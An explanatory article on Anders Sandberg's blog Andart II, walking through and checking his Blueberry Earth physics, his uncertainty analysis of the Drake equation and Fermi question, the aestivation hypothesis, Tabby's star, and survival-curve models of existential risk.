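# Andart II: Anders Sandberg's blog on existential risk, AI and the far future

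## The blog, its author and its method of estimation

Andart II is the personal blog of Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who trained in computational neuroscience and has spent most of his career on the long-term future of humanity. It replaced an older blog, Andart, in August 2014. Its subjects include human extinction, artificial intelligence, alien civilisations, life extension and fractals made of touching circles. They are connected mostly by Sandberg's method, which is to take a question that seems too large or too silly to answer, write down a simple model, put rough numbers into it and report the result.

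Andart had by then run for at least ten years. In a short post there in June 2004, *Screen them all*, Sandberg predicted that governments would find mass health screening irresistible and that it would benefit officials and drug companies far more than citizens. In the blog's last summer, Sandberg (2014) was still announcing new papers there, one on the ethics of simulated brains and one on the medicalisation of love.

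Sandberg has never kept to a schedule on the new blog. Around 2018, he admitted to neglecting Andart II, and blamed a book he was writing and a new addiction to answering physics and astronomy questions on StackExchange, a question-and-answer website. Shortly afterwards he posted *Arguing against killer robot janissaries*, which opposes autonomous weapons on the grounds that they give states too much power over their citizens. The most recent post with a firm date is *Digital Scar Tissue*, about the obsolete online identities that pile up over a long digital life. Sandberg (2025) shared it on the social network Bluesky on 12 November 2025, so the blog was still receiving new posts in its twelfth year.

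### Sandberg and the Future of Humanity Institute

Sandberg was born in 1972 and studied computer science at Stockholm University. His doctoral thesis, on neural network models of memory, dates from 2003 according to the University of Oxford's *Anders Sandberg* page. He chaired the Swedish Transhumanist Association in the late 1990s. Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology to go beyond the present limits of human biology, and on the blog Sandberg assumes this view more often than he argues for it.

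Sandberg has belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy since 2006, according to the Foresight Institute's *Anders Sandberg* page, and did most of his work there at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects. Much of its research concerned existential risk. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) used the term for threats that could cause human extinction or destroy the potential of intelligent life originating on Earth. Here it means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny might therefore be existential even if it killed nobody, while a war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would not be.

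Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. FHI attributed the closure to growing "administrative headwinds" within the philosophy faculty. According to *Neurotech*, an unNatural Selection podcast episode with him, Sandberg now works in Stockholm at the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures, part of the Institute for Futures Studies. His profile at the institute, *Anders Sandberg*, lists among his interests low-probability, high-impact risks and the ways risk models can lead people astray. The second interest is relevant to the blog because in much of it Sandberg builds a model and then discusses his worries about it.

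### What he posts

Some posts began as working papers for colleagues. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (Sandberg, 2017) was originally a small internal FHI paper. It applies the statistics of human lifespans to the survival of the species. Sandberg described it as just playing around with the tools, and thought nobody knew enough to draw up a real mortality table for humanity.

Other posts explain journal papers to general readers. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* proposes that old civilisations might be lying dormant until the universe cools, and Sandberg wrote a popular outline of it with a list of questions and answers. He also reviews books, including Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, about a society of simulated minds, and sometimes answers strangers' questions at length.

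The publications listed on his site are similarly varied. They include a technical roadmap for simulating whole brains, a paper counting the ways to knot a tie, and an article on what Earth would be like if it were shaped like a doughnut.

### Blueberry Earth

Sandberg's best-known answer to a stranger's question is *Blueberry Earth* (2018). A Physics StackExchange user called billybodega had asked what a person on the surface would experience if an equal volume of closely packed but uncompressed blueberries instantly replaced the entire Earth. The site closed the question while Sandberg was still working out his answer, so he posted the answer on his blog. It is a good introduction to his method because it needs only school physics and a reader can check every step.

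He begins with the density of a heap of blueberries. One estimate is 626 kilograms per cubic metre and another is 716, so he uses 700. Earth's average is about 5,510, which means the new planet has about 12.7 per cent of Earth's mass. Because its radius has not yet changed, its surface gravity falls in the same proportion, to 1.25 metres per second squared.

Next he needed to know how much weight a berry can bear. He found no good figure, so he estimated one from kitchen items. A sugar cube (1 gram) will not burst a blueberry, a carton of milk (1 kilogram) will, and 100 grams might. The weight of 100 grams on one square centimetre gives a bursting pressure of about 10,000 newtons per square metre. Pressure inside the heap is density times gravity times depth, so the berries start to burst where 700 × 1.25 × depth reaches 10,000, at about 11 metres, and everything below that turns to pulp.

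Pulp has roughly the density of water, 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, because the air between the berries has gone. The same mass now fits into a smaller ball, with a radius of 5,657 kilometres instead of 6,371, a ratio equal to the cube root of 700/1,000 (0.888). The person on the surface falls 714 kilometres. Without resistance the collapse would take 41 minutes, but rising air and bursting fruit slow it down, and Sandberg expects it to last for hours. Gravity at the new surface is 1.58 metres per second squared, close to the Moon's.

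All that falling releases energy. The gravitational energy of a uniform sphere, meaning the work needed to pull it apart completely, is

(16π²G/15) ρ²R⁵

where G is the gravitational constant, ρ the density and R the radius. A compact ball takes more work to pull apart than a loose one of the same mass, and the difference appears as heat when the loose ball collapses. Sandberg puts this heat at about 4.4 × 10²⁹ joules, or 573 kilojoules for each kilogram of berry. Heating a kilogram of water from freezing to boiling takes about 420. Hence his conclusion that the planet becomes "a roaring ocean of boiling jam", with geysers of air and steam strong enough to throw a few berries into orbit. Far below the jam, pressure squeezes the pulp into a form of ice that stays solid when warm. The planet also spins faster as it contracts, and its day shortens to 19 hours.

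### Checking the numbers

The energy formula in the post has its terms reversed. Sandberg subtracts the pulp's energy from that of the loose berries, but the pulp's is larger, so the formula gives a negative result of −4.56 × 10²⁹ joules (3.61 × 10³⁰ minus 4.07 × 10³⁰). Swapping the terms gives a positive release about 5 per cent larger than his figure. The error is only in the notation and does not affect the jam's temperature.

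He is further off about the Moon, writing that it and the new planet have about equal mass. The planet, at 7.6 × 10²³ kilograms, is roughly ten times heavier. The two bodies do have nearly the same surface gravity, which may be where the idea came from. He is still right that the Moon escapes. A body in a circular orbit has a kinetic energy per kilogram of GM/2r, where M is the central mass and r the distance, and it needs GM/r to escape. If the central mass suddenly falls below half, the body's existing speed is enough. Blueberry Earth keeps about an eighth of the original mass, so the Moon escapes easily.

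In the comments, two readers caught another mistake. Sandberg had written that the small wild bilberries of his Swedish childhood would pack more densely than large American blueberries because of their size. But the share of space that packed spheres fill does not depend on how big they are, just as a photograph of packed circles looks the same whether each circle is a millimetre or a kilometre across.

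In Sandberg's post, ice forms above 9 gigapascals, but the pressure at the planet's centre is only about 4.5 gigapascals, so the planet would have no ice. The core he describes, a little over half the planet's radius, requires a threshold of about 3 gigapascals. Nobody in the comments seems to have noticed the discrepancy.

### The paper

In July 2018 Sandberg turned the post into a short paper of the same name. *Blueberry Earth* (Sandberg, 2018) corrects several of these points. The ice threshold is now 3 gigapascals, and he describes the bilberries as denser only in their "unpacked density", which excludes packing. He adds that spheres as dense as water would form a heap of 634 kilograms per cubic metre if packed at random and 740 if packed as tightly as possible, which puts his figure of 700 between the two. He also found measured bursting loads of 178 to 219 grams, about double his kitchen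 guess, which would move the start of the pulp to 20 or 25 metres down and change nothing else.

| Quantity | Blog post | Paper | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius after collapse | 5,657 km | 5,663 km | 5,657 km |
| Energy released | 4.36 × 10²⁹ J | 4.59 × 10²⁹ J | 4.56 × 10²⁹ J |
| Energy per kilogram | 573 kJ | 603 kJ | 602 kJ |
| Time for the Sun to emit as much | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
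| Moon's kinetic energy per kilogram | 264 kJ | 523 kJ | 522 kJ |
| Energy per kilogram the Moon needs to escape | 169 kJ | 132 kJ | 132 kJ |

The last two columns differ slightly because the paper's figures fit Earth's radius at the equator, while the recalculation uses the average radius. The reversed formula and the sentence about equal masses still appear in the paper.

The paper also adds new material and some new errors. Without an iron core, the planet loses its magnetic field, which exposes its upper atmosphere to particles from the Sun, and over a long time the planet may dry out. The air squeezed from between the berries forms a deep atmosphere, which Sandberg estimates has 211 times the mass of Earth's and a surface pressure 17 times as high. His mass of air would fill the planet's whole original volume at one kilogram per cubic metre, but the gaps take up only about 30 per cent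 of it. He also divided by gravity instead of multiplying when he converted mass to pressure. These two errors almost cancel, and the correct pressure is about 15 atmospheres.

Under 15 atmospheres of pressure, water boils at around 200 °C, and the heat of collapse warms the pulp by only about 144 degrees on average. Sandberg mentions in the paper that steam would raise the boiling point, but he doesn't apply the same reasoning to the air. Once the air had settled, an ocean of jam that started at ordinary temperatures would be at something like 160 °C, which is lethal and hot enough to steam but not to boil. If the jam boils at all, it does so during the violent hours of the collapse.

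He also considers berries squashed together with no air between them, and concludes that Earth would then become a quiet water world and keep its Moon. But a ball of water the size of Earth has 18 per cent of Earth's mass, so by the half-mass rule the Moon would still escape.

### How sure is the answer?

Sandberg calls the energy figure an order-of-magnitude estimate, which aims to be right to within about a factor of ten. That is often enough. For example, the Moon has four times the energy it needs to escape, and no plausible correction to the density of fruit would prevent that. But an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of ten can't settle whether the jam gets hot enough to boil, because 602 kilojoules per kilogram is less than one and a half times what is needed even at Earth's normal air pressure.

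The weak point of the estimate is the density of the berries. In the paper Sandberg also cites a range of 782 to 866 kilograms per cubic metre for rabbiteye blueberries, a different species. Denser berries leave less air to squeeze out, so the planet shrinks less and releases less heat. With a berry density of 866 and the pulp still at 1,000, the heat falls to about 290 kilojoules per kilogram, and berries that began at freezing point would reach only about 70 °C. With a berry density of 626, the heat rises to about 720 kilojoules per kilogram.

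One way to deal with this is to replace the single number with a credence distribution, which is a spread of degrees of belief over the possible values of an unknown quantity. Suppose someone thinks every density between 626 and 866 equally likely. A Monte Carlo simulation would draw a density at random from that range, run the calculation, and repeat this thousands of times to see how the results spread out. With only one uncertain input, the probability can be worked out directly. Pulp that starts at freezing point reaches 100 °C whenever the berry density is below about 800, so the jam probably gets that hot, with a probability of about 73 per cent. Sandberg did not use this method for blueberries, but he does use it for questions with many uncertain inputs, such as the number of civilisations in the galaxy, where multiplying single best guesses can give badly misleading results.

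The 73 per cent is only as reliable as the range it was calculated from, and nobody will ever test it. Sandberg has tested his judgement on shorter-term forecasts. He published probabilities for more than thirty statements about 2016 and scored himself on the blog at the end of the year. His Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), was 0.152. Zero is perfect, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything gets 0.25. He had given 75 per cent to a Democratic victory in the American presidential election and 65 per cent to Britain voting to stay in the European Union, neither of which happened. His near-certain forecasts did well, including 90 per cent that Andart II would remain active, but his less certain ones did worse, and he concluded that he was a bit overconfident. These forecasts covered a single year, so they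 are little evidence of how well he judges events a million years away.

### Reception

The blueberry paper reached a much wider audience than most of his work. Slate interviewed him in August 2018, and The Atlantic, Popular Mechanics and Atlas Obscura also covered the calculation. The Atlantic's headline described it as "roiling planetary scientists", which seems to be as much a pun on boiling jam as a report of controversy. At the end of the paper, Sandberg defends it as an amusing way to teach standard planetary science and points out that astronomers have found much stranger planets than a blueberry Earth around other stars.

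## The Fermi question and the far future of civilisations

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where all the aliens were. The galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, and by most estimates settling all of it would take around ten million years, yet astronomers have found no sign that anyone has done so. Most people call this the Fermi paradox, but Sandberg prefers "the Fermi question" because he thinks the paradox comes from a mistake in arithmetic.

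### How best guesses hide an empty galaxy

The arithmetic is that of the Drake equation, which estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way, as a product of seven factors:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The first six factors in the Drake equation multiply to give the number of new detectable civilisations per year, and L is how long they last on average. If one appeared every ten years and each lasted 10,000 years, the galaxy would contain 1,000 of them at any time.

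*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that an empty sky is surprising only to someone who was confident of finding it full. People become confident by multiplying single best guesses for each factor in the Drake equation, which treats every factor as known when some are very uncertain. Replacing the guesses with ranges that reflect this uncertainty gives a probability distribution for the number of civilisations with a large share near zero, even if its average is in the millions. An empty sky is then unsurprising, and there is no need to suppose that all aliens hide or destroy themselves. Such explanations are also fragile, since even if 99 per cent of a galaxy's civilisations destroyed themselves, plenty could remain.

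A small example shows how the averaging goes wrong. Suppose a galaxy has 100 billion stars, and the chance of a civilisation at each star is equally likely to be one in a billion or one in ten trillion. The average chance is about one in two billion, which gives an expected 50 civilisations. If the chance were known to be that average, the probability of an empty galaxy would be e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². But there is a 50 per cent chance that the lower figure is true, in which case the expected number is 0.01 and the galaxy is almost certainly empty. The correct probability of an empty galaxy is therefore just under one half.

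Sandberg and his co-authors use an example with nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If each factor is set to a best guess of 0.1, their product is one in a billion, the expected number of civilisations is 100, and the chance of an empty galaxy is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead drew the factors at random in a Monte Carlo simulation, 21.45 per cent of the galaxies were empty. The average is still 100, but a minority of very crowded galaxies account for most of it. In the median draw, the expected number is about nine.

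### The inputs

Sandberg and colleagues used the ranges below for the real calculation. Within each range except the one for fl, every order of magnitude is equally likely.

| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R | Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| fp | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| ne | Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| fl | Share of those planets where life starts | Almost 0 to 1 |
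| fi | Share of those where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc | Share of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

They treat the origin of life as a chemical accident that happens at some rate. The chance that it happens on a given planet is

fl = 1 − e^(−λVt)

where λ is the number of times life starts per unit of volume per year, V is the volume of suitable chemical soup and t is the time available. The time could be anything from ten million to ten billion years. The volume is uncertain by 20 orders of magnitude or more, since life might need a whole ocean or only a pocket of brine in ice. The rate is far worse. If life requires a long chain of molecules to fall into the right order by luck, the waiting time grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and nobody knows the length. In the blog post that accompanied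 the paper, also called *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg puts the uncertainty at 100 orders of magnitude or more. The paper has 200, which becomes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one origin of life per planet and with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

The range for intelligence is narrow mainly to keep the graphs readable. Sandberg thinks this factor could be uncertain by 100 orders of magnitude too, because life elsewhere might get stuck with a genetic system that works well but hardly evolves.

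### The results

The paper also includes a version of the analysis that does not depend on its authors' own judgement. For this version, they split published estimates of N, which range from 0.0003 to 100 million, into their separate factors and recombined the factors at random many times. Some of the results differ between the post and the paper.

| Result | Blog post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Published estimates, recombined** | | |
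| Mean N | 27 million | 53 million |
| Median N | About 100 | 100 |
| Chance we are alone in the galaxy | About 30% | 30% |
| Chance we are alone in the observable universe | 8% | 10% |
| **The authors' own ranges** | | |
| Mean N | 27 million | 27 million |
| Median N | About 1 | 0.32 |
| Chance we are alone in the galaxy | 53% | 52% |
| Chance we are alone in the observable universe | 30% | 38% |

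The mean of 27 million comes from the paper's own ranges. The mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, which is about 28 million for the ranges above. Sandberg seems to have copied the figure into the wrong place in the post.

The 52 per cent depends heavily on where the authors centred the curve for the origin of life. Half of their credence is below one origin per planet, and more than nine-tenths of that half is low enough to leave the galaxy empty apart from us. But they chose a generous centre, and they report that moving it up by ten orders of magnitude makes little difference. In a rough recalculation with that shift, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy falls only to about 45 per cent.

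The width of the curve matters more. If the origin of life has the same thousandfold range as intelligence, the chance that N is below one drops to about 26 per cent. An empty observable universe also becomes impossible, because the smallest product the ranges allow is 10⁻⁸ civilisations per galaxy and there are far more than 10⁸ galaxies. So the result for the Milky Way still holds in a weaker form, but the result for the observable universe depends entirely on the huge uncertainty about how life begins.

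The paper supports its wide uncertainty about how often life starts by analogy with proteins, which would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to find their folded shapes by random search. But real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do. Early chemistry may have had shortcuts of its own, and if it did, the lowest rates are irrelevant. Nobody has demonstrated such a shortcut, though, and the paper already gives a probability of about half to life starting on most suitable planets. Life's early start on Earth doesn't settle the matter either, because if intelligence takes a long time to evolve, observers will find themselves on planets where life started early, however rare those planets are.

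### What the silence says about our future

Some step between dead matter and a visible, lasting civilisation must be very unlikely, or we would see many such civilisations. The economist Robin Hanson called this step the Great Filter. If it is behind us, for instance at the origin of life, we are rare but could still have a long future. If it is ahead of us, civilisations like ours nearly always fail. For this reason, Bostrom hoped nobody would find life on Mars. As *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) explains, even extinct or primitive life there would suggest that the early steps are easy and that the filter is still ahead of us.

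Sandberg and his co-authors conclude that the silence is only weak evidence of a filter ahead, because evidence about a product mostly changes the estimate of its most uncertain factor. Suppose one factor could be anywhere from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and another anywhere from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, with every order of magnitude equally likely. We then learn that their product is below 10⁻¹⁰. The narrow factor can't make the product that small by itself, but the wide factor does so over nine-tenths of its range. The typical value (geometric mean) of the wide factor therefore falls about 1,700-fold, while that of the narrow factor falls by about a tenth.

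The origin of life corresponds to the wide factor, and the lifespan of civilisations, uncertain by seven or eight orders of magnitude, to the narrow one. How far the estimates move depends on the observation. Finding nobody around 1,000 stars raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy only from 52 to 53 per cent. A survey of 100,000 galaxies found none whose inhabitants were using most of the starlight. This raises the chance to 66 per cent, assuming an even chance that such engineering is possible and a 1 per cent chance that each civilisation achieves it. The strongest evidence is that nobody seems to have settled our part of the galaxy, which raises the chance to 99.6 per cent. With that observation, the median share of planets with life falls from 0.64 to 3 × 10⁻³⁸, while the median lifespan of civilisations stays at about a million years.

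The best guess is then that the filter is behind us. Sandberg adds that this doesn't make us safe, because a species that got through one unlikely step can still destroy itself. The conclusion would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than seven orders of magnitude.

### Objections

The calculation treats the seven factors as independent. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (Häggström and Verendel, 2015) showed that strong correlations can change what the silence implies about the Great Filter. For example, if the conditions that make life common also tended to make civilisations short-lived, evidence about one would be evidence about the other. Sandberg and colleagues tested two physical sources of correlation, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts sterilising whole regions, and found modest effects. There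 may still be correlations that nobody has thought of.

Another complaint is that recombining guesses from the literature only produces more guesses. Sandberg agrees that the published figures are overconfident and probably too optimistic, since sceptics write fewer papers on the subject. He uses them because they are unfavourable to his case. If even these figures leave a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy, people who trust them should not be surprised by silence. He also points out that the paper's own model doesn't use the published figures, so if its inputs are garbage, they are "at least our own garbage".

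The good news about the filter also depends on how we reason from our own existence. Some philosophers hold that we should reason as if we were drawn at random from all possible observers, which favours universes that contain many of them. *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg's paper on sleeping aliens, notes that on this view we should expect aliens to exist. Someone who accepts it has to give more weight to worlds where life starts easily, and so has to attribute more of the silence to later steps, which makes the good news much less secure.

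"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" removes the clash between a confident expectation of alien civilisations and an empty sky. It does not establish which factor in the Drake equation is small, or why, so Fermi's question remains open. Sandberg acknowledges this in the post, where he describes the result as a statement about knowledge and calls it "armchair astrobiology".

### Sleeping until the universe cools

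The year before, Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković had published a very different answer, the aestivation hypothesis, which is the idea of dormant civilisations mentioned earlier. To aestivate is to sleep through the summer. The civilisations would sleep until the universe is colder because computing would then take less energy.

Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature in kelvins. This is Landauer's limit. Computers can avoid most of this energy use by computing reversibly, without erasing bits, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors. At the 3 kelvins of today's cosmic background radiation, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules, so one joule can erase about 3.5 × 10²² bits. In about 1.4 trillion years the background will reach its final temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins, and one joule could then erase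 3.9 × 10⁵² bits. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* claims this 10³⁰-fold gain. If it were achievable, the mass of the Earth could eventually power more computing than the observable universe could today.

The practical gain is much smaller, because a working computer warms itself. At 10⁻³⁰ kelvins, a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies would have to pause for 10¹⁷ years after each erasure to get rid of the heat. The authors think 10⁻⁸ kelvins is more realistic, which makes the gain about 300 million. If protons decay after 10³³ years and the civilisation has to use its energy before then, its computer must run faster and hotter, at 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ kelvins. The gain is then about 400,000, which might still make a long sleep worthwhile. (The paper gives 10⁸⁰ erasures for this case, but its own figures for power and temperature imply about 10⁹⁰.)

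The hypothesis answers the Fermi question only if six things are true:

1. Some civilisations matured long before ours.
2. They can expand over large volumes of space.
3. They have solved their coordination problems, so that no faction wakes early and spends the savings.
4. They can hold their territory against others while they sleep.
5. At least some of them choose to aestivate.
6. A sleeping civilisation is nearly invisible.

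Sandberg finds the first two plausible, thinks the possible gain supports the fifth, and considers the third and fourth hard to judge. The sixth leads to a test, because sleepers would not want to lose their fuel. Depending on what they valued, they might stop gas from escaping from galaxies, prevent heavy stars from collapsing into black holes, or keep galaxy clusters from drifting apart. Astronomers see no sign of this, which excludes many kinds of sleeper but not those with modest stores.

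Sandberg doesn't think the aestivation hypothesis is the most likely answer to the Fermi question. In his Q&A on the hypothesis, he writes that aliens probably "do not exist or are very far away", and that aestivation is plausible if that is wrong.

### Does waiting pay?

The main published objection is about the physics. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, out of the computer and into something else, which Sandberg and his co-authors assume is the cosmic background. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply, in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, that almost anything could take up the entropy. Heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one can drive an engine that erases bits until the two temperatures are equal. The civilisation uses up one bit of order for each bit it erases, whatever the temperature of the background.

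The universe today is full of matter at different temperatures. A civilisation can therefore start computing now without losing anything, as long as it puts its waste heat into matter it controls and not into open space. Waiting helps only after it has taken over all the matter within reach and brought it to an even temperature. Until then it has a reason to expand as fast as it can, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis requires. Bennett and his co-authors recover Sandberg's result in a model where the civilisation's energy store can't absorb any entropy, but they argue that real matter can.

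Sandberg confirmed to his critics that they had summarised his argument fairly. He had also anticipated the problem in his questions and answers, where he wrote that natural stores of order would make aestivation "pointless", because civilisations would already be dumping their entropy there, but that as far as he knew there were none. A hot star near cold gas looks like such a store, so the critics seem to be right on this point. *Where are the aliens?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast interview with Sandberg, presented the hypothesis to a wide audience. Since April 2019 its page has carried a note that the theory is strongly disputed.

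### What a civilisation wants

Sandberg also asks how a civilisation's values would affect how much space it needs.

A civilisation that wants as many happy minds as possible has what Sandberg calls a local value, because the minds' happiness counts wherever they are. It should spread as far as it can, even though the expansion of the universe will eventually cut its regions off from one another permanently.

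A civilisation that wants to produce the deepest possible philosophy has a nonlocal value, because its parts have to keep communicating, so settlements beyond its own supercluster are useless for that purpose. It could try to bring matter home instead. On the aestivation paper's most careful estimate, this might multiply the supercluster's mass about 2,700-fold, but it would use up 92 per cent of the reachable mass as fuel. Moving galaxies would be very conspicuous, so Sandberg is fairly sure that nobody is doing it.

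Finite values are ones that a civilisation can satisfy completely, such as playing every possible game of chess. It needs enough resources to finish the task and can shut down afterwards. A civilisation content with a pleasant life on one planet may need even less, though it might still send out probes for its own security.

### A test case: the star KIC 8462852

In 2015 many people thought that astronomers might have found aliens building something. The Kepler space telescope had recorded irregular dips in the light of KIC 8462852, also known as Boyajian's star or Tabby's star, the deepest about 22 per cent. One suggested cause was an unfinished Dyson shell, a swarm of collectors that captures much of a star's light.

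Sandberg answered with a calculation in *Likely not even a microDyson*. He and Armstrong had already worked out, in their 2013 paper *Eternity in Six Hours*, how long it would take to build a partial shell out of Mercury. The first collectors power the mining of material for more collectors, so the work speeds up exponentially and takes 31 years. The resulting energy would be enough to send probes to every reachable galaxy. Taking apart the giant planets as well would need a few centuries, so Sandberg allows 1,000 years to enclose KIC 8462852. The star's main lifetime is about 4.1 billion years, and the chance of looking during the right millennium is therefore one in 4.1 million. (He writes 4.3 million.)

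Those odds are for a single star, but Kepler watched about 150,000. If every one of them got a shell at some time, the chance of catching at least one under construction would be about 4 per cent. That is still low, and the assumption is extremely generous. Sandberg also considered a ruined shell, which is much more likely to be seen than one under construction because it might take up to a million years to clump together. Very slow construction would raise the odds too, but the builders' energy use would have to grow by less than a millionth a year. He guessed that the cause would turn out to be "yet another odd natural phenomenon".

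The evidence since then supports him. The dips are deeper in blue light than in red, as expected of fine dust but not of a solid structure. The leading explanation is dust from comets or fragments of a broken-up body. *Evidence for a giant companion orbiting Tabby's star* (Madurga-Favieres, Strøm and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of a companion that could send comets towards the star. Observations from 2019 show a smooth, symmetrical dip of 1.1 per cent that lasted about 21 hours, as if a large planet had crossed in front of the star. The companion's estimated mass is about nine times Jupiter's, but the measurement is only 2.3 standard deviations from zero.

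The object also looks 60 to 70 per cent too wide for a cold planet of that mass. *The anomalously large transiting planet around Boyajian's star* (Zhu and Liu, 2026) suggests that the object has a ring, though the data favour a ring only slightly. *Revisiting orbital recurrence in the dimmings of Boyajian's star (KIC 8462852)* (Socas-Navarro, 2026) argues instead that the dips are caused by fragments of a shattered body that return about every 780 days, and that the object seen in 2019 is the largest surviving piece. The timing of the dips fits this idea about 45 times better than it fits chance. However, if the 2019 object also caused the first great dip, as Socas-Navarro proposes, its period should be 776 days, and Madurga-Favieres and colleagues saw no dip at the time that period predicts. Astronomers have not agreed on a model.

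## Existential risk and AI under uncertainty

If the Great Filter is mostly behind us, the lack of observed alien civilizations is weak evidence about how much longer humanity will last. In February 2017, after Dennis Pamlin suggested drawing up a mortality table for humanity, Sandberg tried a more direct approach in his post on survivorship curves.

### A survival curve for humanity

The hazard rate is the chance of extinction per unit of time, given survival so far. The survival curve, S(t), is the probability of still existing at time t. In the simplest model that Sandberg considers, disasters of random size strike at a rate λ, and each has a probability p of being large enough to kill everyone. If anyone survives, the population recovers before the next disaster. Then

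S(t) = exp(−pλt)

and the hazard rate is pλ. The sizes of the smaller disasters make no difference, since only the fatal ones count. This is a model of state risks, which continue for as long as a situation lasts, such as the risk of asteroid impact.

If a disaster strikes every ten years on average and one in a hundred would kill everyone, the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and humanity has a 37 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years. Halving the hazard now raises that chance to 61 per cent, while waiting 500 years to halve it raises the chance only to 47 per cent. After such a delay, reaching 61 per cent would require removing the hazard completely. Sandberg therefore advises reducing state risks as early as possible.

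Economists often assume an existential risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a figure that comes from Nicholas Stern's work on climate change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that all natural causes, including asteroids and supernovae, together amount to less than one in 870,000 a year, so nearly all of Stern's figure has to come from human activity. But according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the figure is at least ten times too high.

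Someone who finds annual hazards of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent equally credible should average the two survival curves, not the hazards. The average hazard, 0.055 per cent, gives a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving for 10,000 years. Averaging the curves gives 18 per cent, almost all of it from the lower hazard. A single best guess is misleading here for the same reason as in the Drake equation.

The model is also crude because it doesn't account for clusters of disasters, which are more dangerous than the same number spread out because they leave less time to recover. But a constant hazard fits other species fairly well. In one group of fossil plankton, the extinction rate only doubles between the ages of one million and 40 million years, and Sandberg concludes that natural species survival is roughly exponential.

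### Can a species last forever?

With a constant hazard, extinction is eventually certain. Indefinite survival is possible only if the hazard, added up over all future time, has a finite total. A hazard that starts at 0.1 per cent a year and decays by 1 per cent a year adds up to 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, which leaves a chance of e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent, of surviving forever. If it decays by only 0.1 per cent a year, the total is 1 and the chance is about 37 per cent.

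Even if the hazard keeps falling, humanity may have no chance of surviving forever. For example, a hazard of 0.001/(1 + 0.01t) also starts at 0.1 per cent and at first falls by 1 per cent a year, but then falls ever more slowly. With this hazard, humanity would have a 79 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years and a 20 per cent chance of surviving for a billion, but no chance of lasting forever.

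Sandberg suggests that population growth is one way the risk of extinction could fall fast enough. If the population grows exponentially and the sizes of very large disasters follow a power law, the chance of a disaster large enough to kill everyone shrinks exponentially. Growth in the number of independent settlements has a similar effect. He notes that the argument may fail if disasters grow along with the population or strike many places at once.

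That exception covers the risks that worry most people in the field. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that an asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession, but that a few colonists on Mars would hardly stop a machine able to take control of Earth. Settlements light years apart might have time to prepare, but they are many millennia in the future.

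### Will the hazard fall?

Thorstad questions how much reducing existential risk is worth, using a model with the same risk in every century. If each century has value v and carries a risk r, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r, which is only four centuries' worth when r is 20 per cent. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk adds fv, however high r is, so even eliminating this century's risk entirely adds only one century's worth of value.

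Sandberg's example produces a larger gain because he assumes the risk is halved permanently. If the annual risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent, halving it permanently doubles humanity's life expectancy from 1,000 to 2,000 years, while halving it for one century adds about 49 years. This matters for anyone applying his advice, since few policies last for a thousand years.

Reducing risk now is much more valuable if we live in a "time of perils", when risk is high but will soon be very low. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent a century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting a short dangerous period are weak, though he leaves aside the possibility of AI ending the danger.

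*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that the hazard will never fall to almost nothing. This seems right, because someone who gives only 10 per cent credence to the decaying hazard above must accept a 9 per cent chance that humanity lasts forever, and that possibility dominates the expected value of the future.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard might fall as people become richer, because extra consumption then matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. The hazard first rises with technology and then falls. In their illustration, it is 0.1 per cent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and civilisation has a 65 per cent chance of surviving. Jumping ten years ahead along the same path raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because it skips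 ten years of risk.

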